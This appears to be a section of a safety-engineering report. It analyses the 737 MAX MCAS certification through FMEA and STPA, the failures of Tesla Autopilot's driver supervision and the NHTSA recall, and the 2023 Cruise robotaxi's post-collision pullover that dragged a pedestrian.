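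Simulator tests of MCAS left out most of the emergency the pilots faced. The sensor that triggered MCAS also supplied the stall warning and the computers that calculate speed and altitude, so a false reading set off the stick shaker and several alerts before MCAS moved the stabilizer. The pilots had to decide which of several checklists to follow while the column shook and the nose kept dropping. "That's the actual scenario that never got evaluated in the simulator," Dana Schulze, the NTSB's director of aviation safety, told reporters, according to the Daily Herald.

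Engineers could have exposed the problem through fault injection, by feeding a false angle-of-attack reading into a simulator that contained all the connected systems and watching how unwarned crews responded. The simulated systems would have produced the alarms, so the engineers would not have needed to predict them. The test would also have shown what happened when MCAS activated repeatedly.

The pilots lacked information that might have helped them. A supplier's software error left more than 80 percent of the fleet without a warning that the two sensors disagreed. Boeing had also persuaded the FAA that the crew manual need not mention MCAS. Hampton and Daniels connect this to Boeing's aim to spare airlines the cost of simulator training, since contractual guarantees to one airline alone could have cost the company $400 million. In January 2021, Boeing agreed to pay a $243.6 million penalty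 to resolve a criminal charge that it had conspired to defraud the FAA, so the faults in the assessment process explain only part of what went wrong.

Those faults extended beyond Boeing. The NTSB found that the company's assumptions about pilots were consistent with FAA guidance and that Boeing used them for all its models. The NTSB recommended that the FAA require manufacturers to consider every alert that could accompany a failure, and that the agency develop reliable methods for testing such assumptions. In 2002, a joint FAA and industry study had reported that no method existed for estimating how likely people were to make errors with a particular design.

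### Leveson's criticism

Nancy Leveson, the engineer behind the gas-tank example, argues that methods such as FMEA are designed to find broken parts, while many modern accidents come from the way working parts interact, as in ISO's parking-brake example. *STAMP Intro* (2019), a set of slides on her accident model, calls these component-interaction accidents. Software makes interactions more dangerous because it lets designers build systems of almost unlimited complexity.

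In the MAX crashes, a sensor gave a false reading, which is the kind of fault an FMEA lists. MCAS and the stall warning both responded to that reading as their designers had specified. The danger came from their combined effect on the pilots and from the way the trim switches reset MCAS.

In *Limitations of Commercial Aviation Safety Assessment Standards*, Rose (2024), one of Leveson's students, identifies Boeing's unwritten assumption that a faulty MCAS would trim continuously. Boeing's documents state that pilots would recognise continuous nose-down trim as a runaway stabiliser, and the checklist described a movement that "occurs continuously". However, MCAS stopped when the pilots used their trim switches and restarted five seconds after they let go. Rose argues that the industry's standards tell analysts to record the assumptions they already doubt but give them no systematic way to find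 those that nobody has noticed.

### STPA in four steps

Leveson's alternative, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts ask who or what can give each command, what information the decision depends on, and when the command would be dangerous. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) is the practical guide. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) divides the method into four steps, which the table applies to MCAS's nose-down trim command.

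| Step | Application to MCAS |
|---|---|
| 1. Define the purpose of the analysis: the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them | Loss: people die in a crash. Hazard: the nose drops further than the pilots can correct. |
| 2. Model the control structure | MCAS and the pilots can both move the stabiliser. MCAS receives the angle of attack from one sensor. The pilots feel the column, see the trim wheel and receive alerts. |
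| 3. Identify unsafe control actions | MCAS trims the nose down when the angle of attack is not high. |
| 4. Identify loss scenarios | One sensor reads too high. The pilots correct the trim only partly, MCAS trims again five seconds later, and the alerts direct the pilots to a different problem. |

In the third step, analysts consider four ways a command can be unsafe: the controller fails to give it, gives it in the wrong circumstances, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or applies it for too long or too short a time. When analysts consider the timing of MCAS's commands, they find a second unsafe action, in which MCAS trims again before the pilots have finished correcting the first movement.

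The fourth step is to find reasons why a controller would give an unsafe command, including false information about the state of the machine. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives the example of a spacecraft whose computer shuts off the landing thrusters in mid-air because vibration in the legs has registered as touchdown. MCAS had the same weakness, since a single false reading could activate it.

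Analysts also treat the pilots as controllers. One of the pilots' unsafe actions is leaving the electric trim on while MCAS keeps activating. Analysts could identify three reasons a competent crew might do this: the alerts suggest an airspeed problem, the trim movement keeps stopping, and the manual does not mention MCAS. Each reason leads to a change in the design, the training or the tests. Boeing's assessment instead assumed that pilots would respond correctly.

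### Whether the older methods could have worked

KNKT's investigators wrote that an FMEA could have identified the reliance on one sensor, but that the major classification meant Boeing did not have to do one. This finding supports a reply to Leveson, because it means the MAX is not a clear example of an FMEA missing a hazard. Engineers who entered "angle-of-attack sensor reads too high" in a table and followed the signal to every system that used it would have listed the stick shaker, the speed and altitude alerts and MCAS together.

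Boeing might also have classified the failure differently if its assumption about the controls had been correct. On earlier Boeing aircraft, a pilot could stop a runaway stabiliser just by pulling the column, but MCAS overrode this safeguard. Satcom Guru's *Flawed Assumptions Pave Path to Disaster* (2019) argues that Boeing should therefore have classified the failure as hazardous. That classification would have triggered the detailed analysis that KNKT found missing.

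Comparisons of STPA and FMEA give mixed results. *A systems-based analysis method for safety design in rocket testing controllers* (2019), an MIT thesis, applied both to one rocket-testing case. STPA took 83 percent as long as FMEA and produced equivalent findings. Thomas and Van Houdt (2024), in *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety*, report more favourable results for STPA from a trial for the FAA. Experts from the FAA, NASA and three other aviation bodies learned STPA and applied it to real systems whose flaws the organisers had not revealed. They found flaws that separate teams had missed with standard methods.

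Most of these experts also believed that STPA would catch the MAX's problems more reliably than current practice. Their opinion is weaker evidence because they already knew how the aircraft had crashed, and some had missed part of the discussion of the MAX. Thomas, who co-wrote both the evaluation and the STPA handbook, also had an interest in the result. The trial did not cover a full certification project, and according to the report, STPA teams usually need an experienced facilitator.

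The older methods could probably have found the faulty-sensor scenario if Boeing had used them. But Boeing based the severity class on an untested belief about pilots, and that class determined whether the methods were required. Correct assumptions would have made them mandatory, but the process did little to help Boeing find the wrong ones. STPA gives analysts more prompts to question their assumptions, but they can learn how quickly a startled crew will respond only by testing crews under realistic conditions.

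### The redesign

Regulators grounded the MAX for 20 months. Boeing and Hampton and Daniels describe three changes to MCAS:

- **Two sensors:** MCAS compares both angle-of-attack sensors and switches itself off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees.
- **One activation:** It can trim the nose down only once each time the measured angle becomes too high.
- **Limited authority:** It cannot move the stabiliser so far that the pilots are unable to counter it with the column alone.

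The sensor comparison would have disabled MCAS on both accident flights, where the readings differed by about 20 and 59 degrees. It would not help if both sensors gave the same wrong reading, but the other two limits would then keep the aircraft controllable. None of these controls depends on the pilots diagnosing the fault within seconds. Boeing also made the sensor-disagreement warning standard, described MCAS in the crew manual and added simulator sessions to pilot training.

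Regulators in Europe and Canada also asked for a third measurement of the angle of attack, which could be calculated from other instruments, because a computer with only two readings can detect a disagreement but cannot identify which reading is wrong. They also wanted pilots to be able to silence a false stick shaker, since one bad sensor could still set it off. Hampton and Daniels reported in February 2021 that neither change was required for the aircraft's return to service and that the FAA had rejected the stick shaker request.

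## Tesla Autopilot and the driver as safeguard

Tesla expects ordinary car owners to correct Autopilot, as Boeing expected trained pilots to correct MCAS. Autopilot is a driver assistance system that combines Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which keeps a set speed and slows for vehicles ahead, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. The driver has to keep watching the road and deal with anything the system cannot handle, such as a lorry crossing the road or a worn-away lane line. Like Uber's operator, the driver is the control for almost every failure. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) also turns at junctions and responds to traffic lights, but despite its name it too requires a supervising driver.

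### How Tesla checked attention

In 2018, the car judged a driver's attention by measuring torque, the slight turning force that a hand on the steering wheel usually applies. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020), a report on a fatal crash in California, describes what happened when the car detected no torque while following another vehicle on a divided highway at more than 45 mph:

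1. After three minutes, a white light flashed and a message told the driver to apply light force to the wheel.
2. Fifteen seconds later, the car sounded a warning.
3. Ten seconds after that, it sounded a second warning.
4. If the driver did nothing for another five seconds, the car switched on its hazard lights and stopped in its lane.

At 65 mph (105 km/h), a car covers more than five kilometres in three minutes. Pressing any button on the steering wheel also restarted the timer. Torque is a poor measure of attention because a driver can rest a hand on the wheel while reading a phone, and an attentive driver may hold the wheel too lightly for the sensor to detect. In 2021, Tesla began using a cabin camera to check where drivers were looking.

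Tesla's manual described Autopilot's operational design domain as highways with a central divider, clear lane markings and no cross-traffic, but the software did not enforce it. Drivers could switch Autopilot on wherever the car detected lane markings, although the car limited its speed on undivided roads. Tesla told the NTSB that such limits did not apply to driver assistance because "the driver determines the acceptable operating environment".

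In two fatal crashes in Florida, a Tesla on Autopilot drove under the side of a lorry that was turning across the road, and the driver took no evasive action. The first was on a highway in Williston in 2016. The second was in Delray Beach in 2019, on a road with more than 34 side roads and driveways within five miles. After the Williston crash, the NTSB had asked six carmakers to confine such systems to suitable roads. Five replied with the steps they were taking, but Tesla did not reply.

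### The Mountain View crash

On the morning of 23 March 2018, a 38-year-old software engineer at Apple was driving to work in a Tesla Model X on US Highway 101 in Mountain View, California. Autopilot had been on for almost 19 minutes. Ahead, an exit lane split off to the left of his lane. The two lanes were separated by a gore, a widening triangle of paved road that traffic is not supposed to enter, with a concrete barrier at its far end.

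When the car was 171 metres from the barrier, 5.9 seconds before impact, Autosteer steered left into the gore. The paint along the gore's right-hand edge had faded, and Tesla's engineers thought the system had briefly lost that line or had identified a stronger one on the far side. Two seconds later, the car was in the middle of the gore and no longer detected the vehicle it had been following, so it accelerated from 62 to 71 mph, towards the 75 mph the driver had set on the cruise control. The collision warning and automatic emergency braking did not respond because Tesla had designed them to recognise vehicles, not barriers. The driver neither braked nor steered, and he died in hospital.

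The driver had a game open on his phone at the time, and according to the phone's logs, he had used the same game during his commute on each of the four previous mornings. The investigators could not establish whether he was holding the phone, but they concluded that the game had most likely distracted him.

Autopilot's attention check could not have helped the driver, because his final period without torque on the steering wheel began about six seconds before impact, when the check's three-minute timer had barely started. Earlier in the trip, the car had given him two visual alerts and one audible warning, but it gave none in the last 15 minutes, although his hands repeatedly came off the wheel for more than ten seconds.

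The driver knew about this hazard. The car's data show two earlier occasions, on 27 February and 19 March, when Autosteer steered left in what appears to be the same place. Both times he had his hands on the wheel and corrected the car within two seconds. After the second, he messaged a friend that Autopilot had almost led him to hit the median again. He could control this failure when he was attentive, but knowing about it did not keep him attentive.

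Another safeguard, a crushable steel cushion at the end of the barrier, was out of service that morning. A car had flattened it 11 days earlier, and the state had not yet replaced it. The NTSB concluded that the driver would most likely have survived if the cushion had been working.

The board named both Autopilot and the driver in the probable cause of the Mountain View crash, whereas in Tempe it had named only the operator's inattention. It found that Autopilot steered the car into the gore because of the system's limitations, and that the driver did not respond because of distraction and overreliance on Autopilot. It listed the car's ineffective monitoring of the driver as a contributing factor.

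### Why supervision fails

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate tasks because they consider people unreliable, but they leave people the tasks they cannot automate, including watching the machine. Bainbridge cited vigilance research showing that even motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. As automation improves, less happens on the display and the operator gets less practice at taking over.

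In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh measured this effect, now called automation complacency. They asked 24 volunteers to do three tasks at once in a simple flight simulation, one of them automated. The volunteers caught 82 percent of the automation's failures when its reliability varied, but only 33 percent when its reliability stayed constant. In a second experiment, people with nothing else to do monitored the same automation well, so competing tasks seem to matter a great deal. Drivers can have competing tasks too, since a carmaker cannot keep them away from their phones.

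Drivers also learn to satisfy an attention check without paying more attention. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, reported in 2024 on 14 people who drove more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot. They triggered 3,858 attention warnings, about half of them while they had at least one hand on the wheel. After the first week, they let far fewer warnings escalate because they had learned to nudge the wheel promptly, but they also spent more time looking away and doing other things. Fourteen drivers are too few to give a reliable rate for all owners, but the study shows why a fall in escalated warnings is weak evidence of better supervision.

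Even a driver who notices a problem needs time to respond. In 2019, Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues combined 129 studies and found that drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to take over from automated driving. In 2017, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 people in a simulator at 70 mph to resume control when there was no emergency. The median time was 4.6 seconds for drivers with nothing else to do and 6.1 seconds for drivers who were reading, and the slowest took more than 25 seconds.

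The table converts these times into distances. The last column applies them to the Mountain View crash. It counts each time from when Autosteer turned left and assumes that the driver then braked at 7 m/s², the limit in Uber's software.

| Takeover time | Basis | Distance covered at 70 mph | Result at Mountain View |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 seconds | The driver's own earlier corrections | 63 m | The car stops before the barrier |
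| 2.7 seconds | Average of the 129 studies | 84 m | The car stops before the barrier |
| 4.6 seconds | Unhurried drivers with no other task | 144 m | The car hits the barrier at about 43 mph |
| 6.1 seconds | Unhurried drivers who were reading | 191 m | The car hits the barrier at 71 mph |

Drivers in an emergency usually respond faster than unhurried ones, and steering back into the lane would have taken less room than stopping. But participants in most takeover experiments receive a signal to take control. The Mountain View driver received none, so he first had to notice the error himself.

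### NHTSA's investigation

NHTSA examined Autopilot after the Williston crash and closed the inquiry in January 2017 without identifying a defect. The NTSB criticised NHTSA for never evaluating whether the steering-wheel check kept drivers engaged or how often owners misused the system. A later investigation, EA22002, addressed both questions. It grew out of an inquiry into Teslas that had hit emergency vehicles at the roadside and covered about two million cars by the time it closed in April 2024.

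As NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) explains, the investigators reviewed 956 crashes in which somebody had alleged that Autopilot was on. They set aside 489, because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off or the crash was otherwise unrelated. The remaining 467 fell into three groups:

- In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or obstacle in its path, although an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe.
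- In 145, the car lost grip, for example on a wet road, and left its lane.
- In 111, the driver turned the wheel enough to switch off Autosteer, apparently without realising it. The cruise control stayed on, so the car kept its speed while nobody was steering.

The strongest evidence is that hazards were often visible well before impact. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), an attentive driver would have seen the hazard at least five seconds before impact in 59 of the 109 frontal crashes where investigators could measure this, and at least ten seconds before in 19 of those 59. In 82 percent of the 135 incidents where the car's records showed the driver's response, the driver did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. Thirteen of the frontal crashes were fatal, killing 14 people.

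These figures show that many drivers were not watching, even though they met Tesla's requirements for engagement. As with Avride's crashes, the figures do not show what share of the system's errors the drivers caught. They also do not show that the same drivers would have been safer without Autopilot.

NHTSA compared designs as well as crashes, and called Tesla an "industry outlier". Autopilot was easy to switch on and worked in many places, but had a weak check on the driver's attention. When the driver steered, it resisted and then switched Autosteer off. The other makers' systems that NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed helping, which makes it easier for a driver to stay involved. NHTSA added that the name "Autopilot" could lead people to trust the system too much, while competitors use words such as "assist".

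### The recall and the doubts about it

On 12 December 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, accepting that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". It delivered the remedy as a software update. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists its five parts:

- an option to start Autopilot with one pull of a lever, in which case overriding the steering also switches off the cruise control
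- stricter attention checks near traffic lights and stop signs away from highways
- closer monitoring just after the driver switches Autopilot on
- a one-week suspension for drivers who repeatedly ignore warnings
- larger and higher alerts on the screen in some models

On the day it closed the investigation, NHTSA opened a new one, RQ24009, into whether this remedy worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes in updated cars, in the same three groups as before. NHTSA's testers found no difference in when warnings began before and after the update if the cabin camera was covered. The one-pull option was the part of the remedy meant to prevent crashes like the 111 in which the driver had switched off only the steering. But the testers found that drivers could turn the option off while driving, and on cars already sold it was off until the owner enabled it.

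Twenty crashes among two million cars do not prove that the update failed. To judge its effect, investigators need the distance driven on Autopilot with and without the update, and NHTSA asked Tesla for those figures by week. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) records that 98.8 percent of the cars had received the update by January 2026, but this figure does not show whether their drivers pay more attention.

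Tesla stopped offering Autopilot on new cars in the United States in January 2026, keeping cruise control as standard and selling FSD by subscription. The recalled cars remain in use, so it still matters whether the remedy works.

### Tesla's case

Tesla has long held that Autopilot does not make a car self-driving and requires a fully attentive driver (The Washington Times, 2024). Tesla did a good deal to tell drivers this. The Model X manual contained more than 50 warnings about Autopilot's limits, owners had to accept a screen of conditions before they could enable Autosteer, and a reminder to keep their hands on the wheel appeared every time they switched it on. The Mountain View driver had used the system for months and had seen it make this error, but he most likely played a game anyway, in a state that bans holding and operating a phone while driving. People also neglect the road in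 ordinary cars. The NTSB cites 3,166 deaths in US crashes involving distracted drivers in 2017, and a car that keeps its lane while the driver looks away may prevent some such crashes.

This is a strong argument that drivers share responsibility, but a weaker one that the design was safe, because a warning controls a hazard only if people keep obeying it after hundreds of uneventful trips. Tesla could also have shortened the time it let drivers keep their hands off the wheel. European rules required a visual warning after at most 15 seconds, and Tesla told the NTSB that its cars in Europe complied.

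Tesla's best evidence for Autopilot's safety is its crash rate. For the third quarter of 2025, the company reported one crash for every 6.36 million miles driven with Autopilot, compared with a US average of one for every 702,000 miles, a ninefold difference. The two figures don't measure the same thing, however, so the difference doesn't show that Autopilot with an imperfect supervisor is far safer than ordinary driving.

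Tesla's crash figures probably do not show that Autopilot is safer than ordinary driving. NHTSA notes that Tesla typically counts crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device, and that only 18 percent of crashes reported to US police involve an airbag. If Tesla's figure covered only airbag crashes and the national figure covered all police-reported crashes, a fleet of average safety would look 5.6 times as safe as the average. Tesla also misses some severe crashes, because the car may have no mobile signal or the impact may destroy its antenna. People use Autopilot mostly on highways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. A fair test would compare similar cars and drivers on similar roads. Even a favourable result would reflect Autopilot and its drivers together, so it would not show that a better attention check was unnecessary.

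Tesla's figures for FSD face similar criticism. In June 2026, the Office of Senator Markey (2026) cited a Reuters investigation in a letter to NHTSA, writing that Tesla appeared to have promoted FSD with misleading and incomplete statistics. Markey, a Democrat, has long pressed for stricter rules on such systems, so the Reuters investigation deserves more weight than the letter.

Two official decisions in July 2026 favoured Tesla. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that NHTSA ended a four-year inquiry into sudden braking because it had found little demonstrated hazard. Two weeks later, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (Campbell, 2026) reported a finding that supports Tesla's view of the driver's responsibility. NHTSA was also investigating that crash. If a driver overrides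 the system, the software does not decide how the car then moves, so it would be a mistake to blame FSD for every crash in which it had been on. But the 111 crashes in EA22002 show that an override is not always deliberate, so investigators also have to ask whether the driver understood what the car would do next.

### The Florida verdict

In August 2025, a Miami jury weighed the two kinds of responsibility against each other in a case about an April 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. A Tesla Model S on Autopilot ran through a junction at the end of a road and hit a parked vehicle, killing a 22-year-old woman standing beside it and seriously injuring her boyfriend. The driver had dropped his phone and was reaching for it. He was also pressing the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, and Tesla argued that this made him solely responsible.

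The jury assigned 67 percent of responsibility to the driver and 33 percent to Tesla. It ordered the company to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal. In February 2026, the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

The verdict concerns a single crash and set no engineering standard, but the jury found Tesla partly at fault even though the driver was clearly at fault too. A company that treats the driver as its safeguard may therefore have to pay damages when the driver fails in a way the company could have foreseen.

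### Full Self-Driving under investigation

FSD gives drivers more to supervise because it operates on city streets as well as highways. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Tesla about manoeuvres that may have broken traffic law and about FSD's ability to detect and respond to signals, signs and lane markings (*Information Request ID PE25012-01*, 2025). Tesla needed until March 2026 to supply the videos and vehicle data for the incidents, according to its correspondence with NHTSA (2026).

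Another investigation concerns glare, fog and other conditions that impair the cameras. NHTSA opened it in October 2024 and has since upgraded it to an engineering analysis because of nine crashes, one of them fatal. KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes* reports that it covers 3.2 million vehicles. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reports that an engineering analysis typically precedes a recall, and that this was the third FSD investigation then under way.

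According to Transport Topics, the agency is mainly concerned that FSD does not properly detect when its cameras are impaired or warn the driver. A driver can see fog or low sun through the windscreen but cannot tell how much these impair the cameras. Tesla has written an update to address the problem, but CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes* reports that it might have prevented only three of the nine crashes.

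### When a human is an effective control

A driver supervising the car needs enough time to act. The NTSB cites an earlier NHTSA finding that in most crashes the driver has less than three seconds to notice the danger and react. That is close to the average time drivers take to resume control in experiments where a signal prompts them. For errors that develop this quickly, the car needs a control that does not depend on the driver, such as emergency braking that recognises barriers and crossing lorries at highway speed. Engineers can identify these errors by injecting faults on a closed track, with ordinary drivers who do not expect the faults.

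A supervising driver also needs to know what the car has failed to detect. In June 2018, Tesla added an immediate alert for drivers whose hands are off the wheel when the car detects unusual lane lines. The NTSB could not say whether this would have prevented the Mountain View crash, and such an alert works only if the software detects that it may be misreading the road.

Authority means that the driver's commands take effect and have predictable results. The Mountain View driver had authority, since a light turn of the wheel had corrected the car twice before. The drivers who cancelled the steering but left the cruise control running also had authority over the car, without understanding which functions were still on. Having one action switch off both functions would remove that confusion, provided the maker does not make this setting optional.

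A carmaker that depends on the driver's attention has to measure it directly and respond within seconds when it lapses. Cadillac's Super Cruise already did part of this in 2018 by tracking the driver's head position with an infrared camera. A NHTSA study cited by the NTSB found that drivers stayed more attentive when prompted after two seconds of inattention instead of seven, and regained control more effectively when an alert combined a visual signal with sound or vibration. More frequent prompts may annoy drivers or teach them to respond without looking properly, so engineers should test a monitor over weeks and record where drivers look rather than how quickly they silence the prompts.

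Finally, Autopilot should be unavailable on roads where its known weaknesses would require too much of the driver. The NTSB found that cars with such systems could already identify the type of road they were on, so Tesla could have kept Autopilot off roads like those in Williston and Delray Beach without developing a better detector. This restriction would not have helped the Mountain View driver, who needed the other controls because he was on a divided highway of the kind the manual recommended.

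## The Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian, 2023

A driverless car has no driver to correct it, so its makers have to decide in advance what it will do when something goes wrong. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had run driverless taxis in San Francisco since September 2021. On the night of 2 October 2023, one of them ran over a pedestrian after another car hit her and threw her into its lane. The robotaxi stopped, then began a manoeuvre that Cruise had designed to reduce risk after a collision, dragging her 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with severe injuries.

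Cruise (2024) published two investigations it had commissioned: a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent, and a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on Cruise's dealings with regulators. Koopman (2024), a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, combined their timelines in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* and drew the safety lessons that both had left out of scope. Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors but no regulators, and the published version of Exponent's analysis is heavily redacted. Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports show Cruise in the best possible light, so the facts in them that count against the company are the easiest to trust.

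### The crash

The robotaxi and a Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light, with the robotaxi in the right-hand lane. After the light turned green, a pedestrian stepped onto the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph without braking, carried her on its bonnet and roof for 1.7 seconds, and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The Nissan's driver fled.

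The robotaxi began braking a quarter of a second before it hit her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h). Its left front wheel ran over her. The car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact and moved off again about a twentieth of a second later. Over the next seven seconds it dragged her at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h), then stopped with a rear wheel on her legs.

Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too. It also calculated that the robotaxi would have missed her if it had begun braking the moment she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact, but that left no time to detect her first. The Nissan had struck her 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did, in full view of the robotaxi's cameras, so a system that treated a collision in the next lane as a reason to brake would have had about two seconds to start braking. Exponent's summary, however, suggests that the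 robotaxi might have hit her even then.

### How the car chose to pull over

After a collision, Cruise's software chose between staying still and pulling over. Exponent's account of the decision can be set out in five steps:

1. The software detected that the car had hit something.
2. It judged what the car had hit. Anything other than a vehicle counted as a vulnerable road user, meaning a person outside a vehicle, so the software did not have to recognise a pedestrian.
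3. It judged where the impact was, using tracking data from just before the collision. The laser scanners could see little of the pedestrian except a raised leg, bent towards the next lane, so the software wrongly placed her at the side of the car.
4. It chose a response. A frontal impact would have led to an emergency stop, but the software treated a side impact as less serious and ordered a stop in the outermost lane.
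5. It checked whether the car was already in that lane. It was, but the lane's edge had the wrong label on the software's map, so the car set off to look for a place to stop.

Exponent found no evidence of a hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the incident. The misjudged impact was a functional insufficiency, like the failed path predictions in Tempe, but the map label was an ordinary data error. The car would probably have stayed still if it had located the impact correctly or if its map had been correct.

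The rule in the fourth step was also doubtful, because a pedestrian struck by the side of a car can fall in front of its rear wheels. Even a correct report of a side impact would not have shown that the car could safely drive away.

### The minimal risk condition

The Cruise robotaxi pulled over to reach a minimal risk condition. Koopman points out that the industry document defining the term requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Despite the name, a car in that condition need not be in the safest state available.

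Pulling over often reduces risk, because a car stopped in a traffic lane can be hit from behind or delay an ambulance. However, the car has to drive to the roadside, and whatever made it stop may also make driving dangerous. In San Francisco, the robotaxi had already come to a stable stop when it tried to pull over with a person underneath it.

Koopman writes that the pullover undoubtedly made the pedestrian's injuries much worse. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars in the state, said only that it increased the risk of further injury and may have caused it.

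An analyst could have found this hazard by examining the fallback as critically as normal driving. In STPA, the method described in the section on the 737 MAX, analysts identify when each command would be unsafe. The command to pull over after a collision, for example, is unsafe when somebody is under the car or touching it.

### Evidence the car did not use

The robotaxi first detected the pedestrian 38 seconds before it hit her, and correctly classified and tracked her until just after the Nissan struck her. The table lists the later evidence from Exponent's analysis, with times measured from the robotaxi's impact.

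| Seconds | Evidence | What the car did |
|---|---|---|
| −4.8 | Its predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian were consistent with a collision | Checked both paths for conflicts with its own route, but not with each other |
| −2.9 | A camera recorded the Nissan hitting her | Held its speed, then accelerated gently |
| −0.8 | She landed in its lane, about 6.5 metres ahead | Began braking half a second later |
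| 0 to 8.8 | A camera on the left showed her feet and lower legs | Detected the legs briefly but did not classify or track them |
| 0.2 | A wheel ran over her and set off the antilock brakes | Came to a stop, then pulled away |
| 3.8 | The traction control came on as her body resisted the car's motion | Kept going |
| 5.8 | The left rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others | Began its final stop |

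Each signal alone had an innocent explanation. Wheels slip on wet paint, and tracking software often loses objects for a moment. Together they pointed strongly to a trapped person, because someone the car had been tracking had vanished a few metres away just before the car hit something. But Cruise's software had no step that combined the signals.

The last line of the table is the most instructive. Luu, who published detailed notes on the Quinn Emanuel report, explains that the car stopped because its software mistook the mismatch between the wheels for a failed wheel-speed sensor. Without that diagnosis, the car could have kept driving for up to 100 feet (30 metres) while looking for a place to stop. The check that ended the dragging was designed for a broken sensor, but stopping was also the right response to dragging a pedestrian.

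### Whether anyone could have foreseen it

Cruise's staff thought it unreasonable to expect a car to anticipate such a crash. According to Koopman, they used terms such as "unrealistic" and "insane hypothetical", and Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, reportedly called the crash an "edge case". They had a point about the exact sequence, since few analysts would have listed a Nissan hitting a pedestrian, carrying her on its roof and dropping her in front of a robotaxi.

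Engineers can design a control for a hazard without anticipating its cause. The hazard here was that the car might move while a person was underneath it. A cyclist who falls or a child who runs out from between parked cars could also end up under the car, and the same control would protect them too. Engineers need to foresee only that the car may hit someone and then lose track of where that person is. Cruise had accepted that the car may hit someone, since its software treated any unidentified object as a possible person.

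The danger before the impact was also foreseeable. Koopman notes that the pedestrian, caught between two streams of traffic, might have seen the Nissan coming and run back into the robotaxi's lane. A car that slowed down near anyone stranded in the road would have been better prepared for that or for the impact that occurred. The robotaxi instead accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was crossing its lane, because it predicted that she would be out of the way by the time it arrived. Koopman argues that this may have broken a California law on approaching pedestrians in crosswalks. The law requires drivers to slow down or take other action needed to protect the pedestrian, so a breach is not certain.

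The problem was also too frequent to ignore. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimates that its software could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. One car would take a long time to drive that far, but a large fleet would not. Bauranov's *A Crash Course for Robotaxis* reports that Waymo, Cruise's main rival, had logged 200 million miles by February 2026. Over that distance, Cruise's estimate implies between 2 and 20 such collisions.

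Bauranov, a consultant and former aviation safety researcher, also describes a Waymo car that hit a metal barrier eight months after the Cruise crash and tried to pull over. The barrier hooked onto the car, and the car scraped five parked vehicles as it pushed the barrier along. He writes that robotaxis have since kept moving after hitting cyclists, pedestrians and pets, though he gives no figures. The barrier case is useful evidence because a rule against moving after contact would have helped there too, even though the cause was entirely different.

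Cruise made its estimate in about three weeks from old driving data and simulations, and it could have done similar work before the crash. Engineers could also have tested the fallback by fault injection. They could have replayed a recorded frontal collision with the impact location changed to "side" and a wrong lane edge in the map, then checked whether the car moved. On a closed track, they could have placed a dummy low in front of the bumper, where the laser scanners detect objects poorly.

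### Waiting for a person to confirm

A simple control would have kept the car still after any collision with a possible person until a human confirmed that it was clear to move. Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, argues that waiting for remote confirmation could have avoided the dragging entirely. The software had the wrong impact location and the wrong lane edge, but these errors would not have mattered because the rule needed only what the software got right, that the car had hit something and that it might be a person.

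The rule's main drawback is that stopped cars block roads, and Cruise was already under pressure over that. Smart Cities Dive reports complaints about stranded cars almost from the start of the service, and accusations that they interfered with emergency vehicles. Koopman suggests that this criticism may have encouraged Cruise to have its cars clear the lane quickly. A stationary car is also more likely to be hit on a fast road than on a city street with a 25 mph limit, so engineers would need to analyse a motorway version of the rule separately.

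For collisions with people, the added delay would probably be small. Of the 2,759 reports in NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) about how Cruise's cars avoided pedestrians or behaved after collisions, only five involved a car hitting a pedestrian, and paramedics and police usually need the lane after such a collision anyway. The total number of stops would be higher because the rule would also apply to animals, debris and other objects that the software could not identify. If the connection to the remote operator failed, staff would have to go to the car. After this collision, Cruise's first support workers arrived within 10 to 15 minutes.

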